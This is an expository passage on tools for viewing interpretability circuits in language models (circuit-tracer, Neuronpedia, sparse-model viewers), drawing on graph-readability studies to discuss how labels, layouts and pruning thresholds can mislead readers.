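Anthropic's public viewer is a simplified version of the one its researchers use. Ameisen and colleagues describe the public version, which is free to reuse, as useful for inspecting graphs that already have labels. The internal version has more analysis tools for rapid exploration. Users can rearrange its grid of panels, which made it easier to try new ideas and to display dozens to thousands of features. People using the public version lack these extra tools even when they work on unlabelled graphs, which are harder to interpret.

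Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the May release of the circuit-tracer library and a version that runs on the Neuronpedia website. Using the library takes some programming and, for most models, a powerful graphics processor, while the website requires neither. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other methods or models to the website. At first, Neuronpedia could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the site had added interventions, a second model (Qwen3-4B) and sideways scrolling for long prompts.

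In their joint replication, published the same month, Lindsey and colleagues reported that people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. This shows that the tool made graphs easy to produce, but the count doesn't measure how many of them anyone labelled, tested or understood.

The library supports more models than the website. A download page for version 0.5.0, which credits Hanna and colleagues, lists these:

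| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |

Gemma 3 requires an experimental mode that is slower and may lack some functions. Its transcoders come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). All these models have public weights. Circuit-tracer needs the weights to read a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it on models with private weights.

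The standard viewer shows what attention carried between words but not why the model attended there. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an extension from the research group OpenMOSS that adds attention features to the graph. It is available on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B and draws attention features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. When a reader selects a triangle, a side panel lists the features and feature pairs that did most to direct attention from one position to another. A single head can have tens of thousands of such pairs, so showing only the strongest ones for the selected node is probably the only practical way to include them.

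In Anthropic's *headvis*, a user instead picks an attention head and sees the texts on which it is most active and where it attends in them. The tool can also break a single attention link down into pairs of features. *Headvis* helps users learn what a head generally does, while the OpenMOSS graph shows what attention did on one prompt.

### Viewers for weight-sparse models

A weight-sparse model needs a different display because its circuits consist of the model's own neurons, channels and weights. Gao and colleagues released their sparse models, the circuits they found and code for viewing them. In OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the user selects a model, a task, a set of pruning results and a maximum number of nodes. The user can change this maximum to compare smaller and larger circuits for the same task.

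Neuronpedia's viewer for one of these models centres on a single MLP neuron. It uses vertical lines to show the residual channels the neuron reads from and writes to, and places other neurons that use those channels at the sides. It covers only the MLPs, so a reader could find the quote detector in the string-closing circuit but not the attention head that uses it. Lin and colleagues warn that the work hasn't been fully validated and advise caution in using it for research.

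Neurons in this model can have one meaning when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the Python keyword "for", and its strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted". The viewer shows both sets of texts side by side. A standard feature page, designed for activations that are never negative, would have hidden the second meaning.

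Weightpedia, a website by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, lets readers inspect individual weights. For each weight, it shows the passages where removing it matters most and uses colours to mark which next tokens become more or less likely. One weight, from Drori's sparse model, matters mainly near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice". The display makes it easy to guess when a weight matters, but it doesn't show how weights work together.

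### Experiments on reading drawn graphs

Researchers who study graph drawing have tested how well people read node-link diagrams, which show nodes as points and edges as lines between them. Most experiments measure speed and accuracy. In 2009, Weidong Huang, Peter Eades and Seok-Hee Hong argued that this can miss real differences, because people may perform equally well with two diagrams but have to work much harder with one of them. They combined accuracy, time and mental effort into a single measure of efficiency:

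$$E = \frac{z_{accuracy} - z_{effort} - z_{time}}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the experiment. Suppose two diagrams are average for accuracy and time. If effort is half a standard deviation below average for the first and half a standard deviation above for the second, their efficiencies are 0.29 and −0.29. The measure was tried out in a user study. It would suit a comparison of two circuit viewers, since a researcher might reach the same answer with both but be able to use only one of them for hours.

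In an experiment published in 2020, Vahan Yoghourdjian and colleagues asked people to find the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of 25 to 175 nodes, some with many more edges than others. The researchers measured accuracy and time, asked participants about the tasks, and recorded brain activity, pupil size and heart rate. Participants had significant difficulty with dense graphs of more than 50 nodes and sparse graphs of more than 100. Features of the whole drawing, such as its size and the number of crossing edges, generally mattered more than features of the path itself.

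Cognitive load rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because participants had given up. Giving up can inflate the efficiency measure. Someone who gives up early and is one standard deviation below average on accuracy, effort and time gets an efficiency score of 0.58, which is better than average. A study of circuit viewers should therefore report accuracy separately.

A graph can also be drawn as a matrix, with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever two nodes are connected. Mohammad Ghoniem, Jean-Daniel Fekete and Philippe Castagliola compared matrices with node-link diagrams in 2004, using 36 participants, seven tasks and graphs of 20 to 100 nodes. Matrices were better for most tasks once a graph had more than 20 nodes, but node-link diagrams were consistently better for finding paths. This is a reason to keep node-link diagrams for circuits, since circuit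 readers spend much of their time tracing paths. The viewers already combine the two forms to some extent, because a list of the selected node's strongest inputs resembles one row of a matrix.

Pruned attribution graphs are often larger than the graphs people struggled with:

| Graph | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Tested by Yoghourdjian and colleagues | 25 to 175 |
| Acronym prompt, default pruning | 55 |
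| Acronym prompt, pruning threshold of 0.95 | 236 |
| 99 graphs from Neuronpedia | 24 to 433 |
| Dallas circuit in Gemma, pinned nodes | 26 (12 after grouping) |

The graphs from Neuronpedia can also have tens of thousands of edges, far too many to follow by eye. Only the circuit the reader assembles by hand is clearly within the range where people did well.

These comparisons are rough because participants in the path-finding experiment had to trace routes through the drawing, while a circuit viewer lists each node's neighbours in order of strength. In 2005, Colin Ware and Robert Bobrow found that highlighting the connections of a selected node let people answer simple questions about much larger diagrams than they could read unaided. A person with a good viewer might therefore be able to read a graph with more than 100 nodes.

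Besides tracing paths, a circuit reader has to interpret every feature, which may take minutes of reading example texts, and judge whether a chain of features makes sense as an explanation. Someone could follow every path correctly in a 12-node graph and still misunderstand it because one label was wrong.

### Example texts that suggest the wrong label

A viewer's choice of example texts can encourage wrong labels. Ameisen and colleagues mistook a lookup-table feature for one that represents sums ending in 5 because the examples also showed the text after the point where the feature was active. They also had trouble judging how precise the features for approximate size were, and whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just appeared to because those inputs were common in the texts.

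In the plots that exposed these mistakes, a feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on last digits appears as a grid. Each plot covers every pair of numbers in the range, so it includes any that contradict a label. Most concepts have no such complete set of inputs, so readers usually have to rely on a sample.

The source of the sample also matters. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron in BERT, an older language model, could appear to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Lin and colleagues had a related problem with the weight-sparse model, which had learned only a simplified kind of Python. Ordinary code contained words the model had never seen, and the resulting examples were impossible to interpret until the researchers replaced those words.

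Automatic labels can hide such problems. Neuronpedia shows a label written by a language model for each feature, so readers can skip the example texts. The usual labelling method described parts of the Python model as "snippets of code", which is true of everything the model reads. Lin and colleagues wrote new instructions that produced more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Readers should therefore check the example texts at least for the features that the explanation depends on.

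### Layouts that suggest a false order

In the full graph, nodes usually appear above the words where they are active, with later layers higher up. Influence can only run upwards or across to later words, but a lower node doesn't necessarily affect the nodes above it. The height of a CLT feature can also mislead, since it shows only where the feature reads from the model. For example, the Copenhagen features in layer 1 replace a chain that spanned several layers when per-layer transcoders were used.

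Simplified diagrams show less of the order in which the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues note that the positions of nodes in their intervention diagrams do not correspond to positions in the prompt unless they state otherwise. Grouping also combines features from very different layers. In the Dallas circuit for Gemma, the six "Texas" features are in layers 4 to 20, and the four features for naming a capital city are in layers 7 to 21. Only 14 of the 24 possible pairs are in the right order for the Texas feature to affect the capital feature directly, but an arrow between the two boxes may lead a reader to think that the model first identifies Texas and then works on naming a capital. A viewer could reduce this confusion by showing each supernode's range of layers beside its label.

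### Thresholds that readers leave unchanged

A graph opens at a pruning threshold that someone else chose, often the default of 0.8. The two example circuits that Hanna and colleagues published use lower thresholds, 0.6 for Dallas and 0.7 for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan. The threshold is set in the web address, so readers who follow the links see fewer nodes at first than they would at the default. This keeps the examples simple, but readers won't know that more of the graph is missing unless they notice the setting.

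The filter in circuit-tracer's viewer can only make the graph smaller. The library prunes the graph before creating the viewer's files, so the graph's creator has to regenerate those files at a higher threshold to restore the deleted nodes. Someone who receives only the pruned graph can't check whether those nodes would have supported a different explanation.

Nobody seems to have measured how often readers change the threshold, or whether doing so changes their conclusions. Researchers could show people the same graph at several default settings and see whether readers describe different mechanisms. Meanwhile, anyone who shares a graph could state its threshold and completeness score next to the diagram and include a second version with more nodes.
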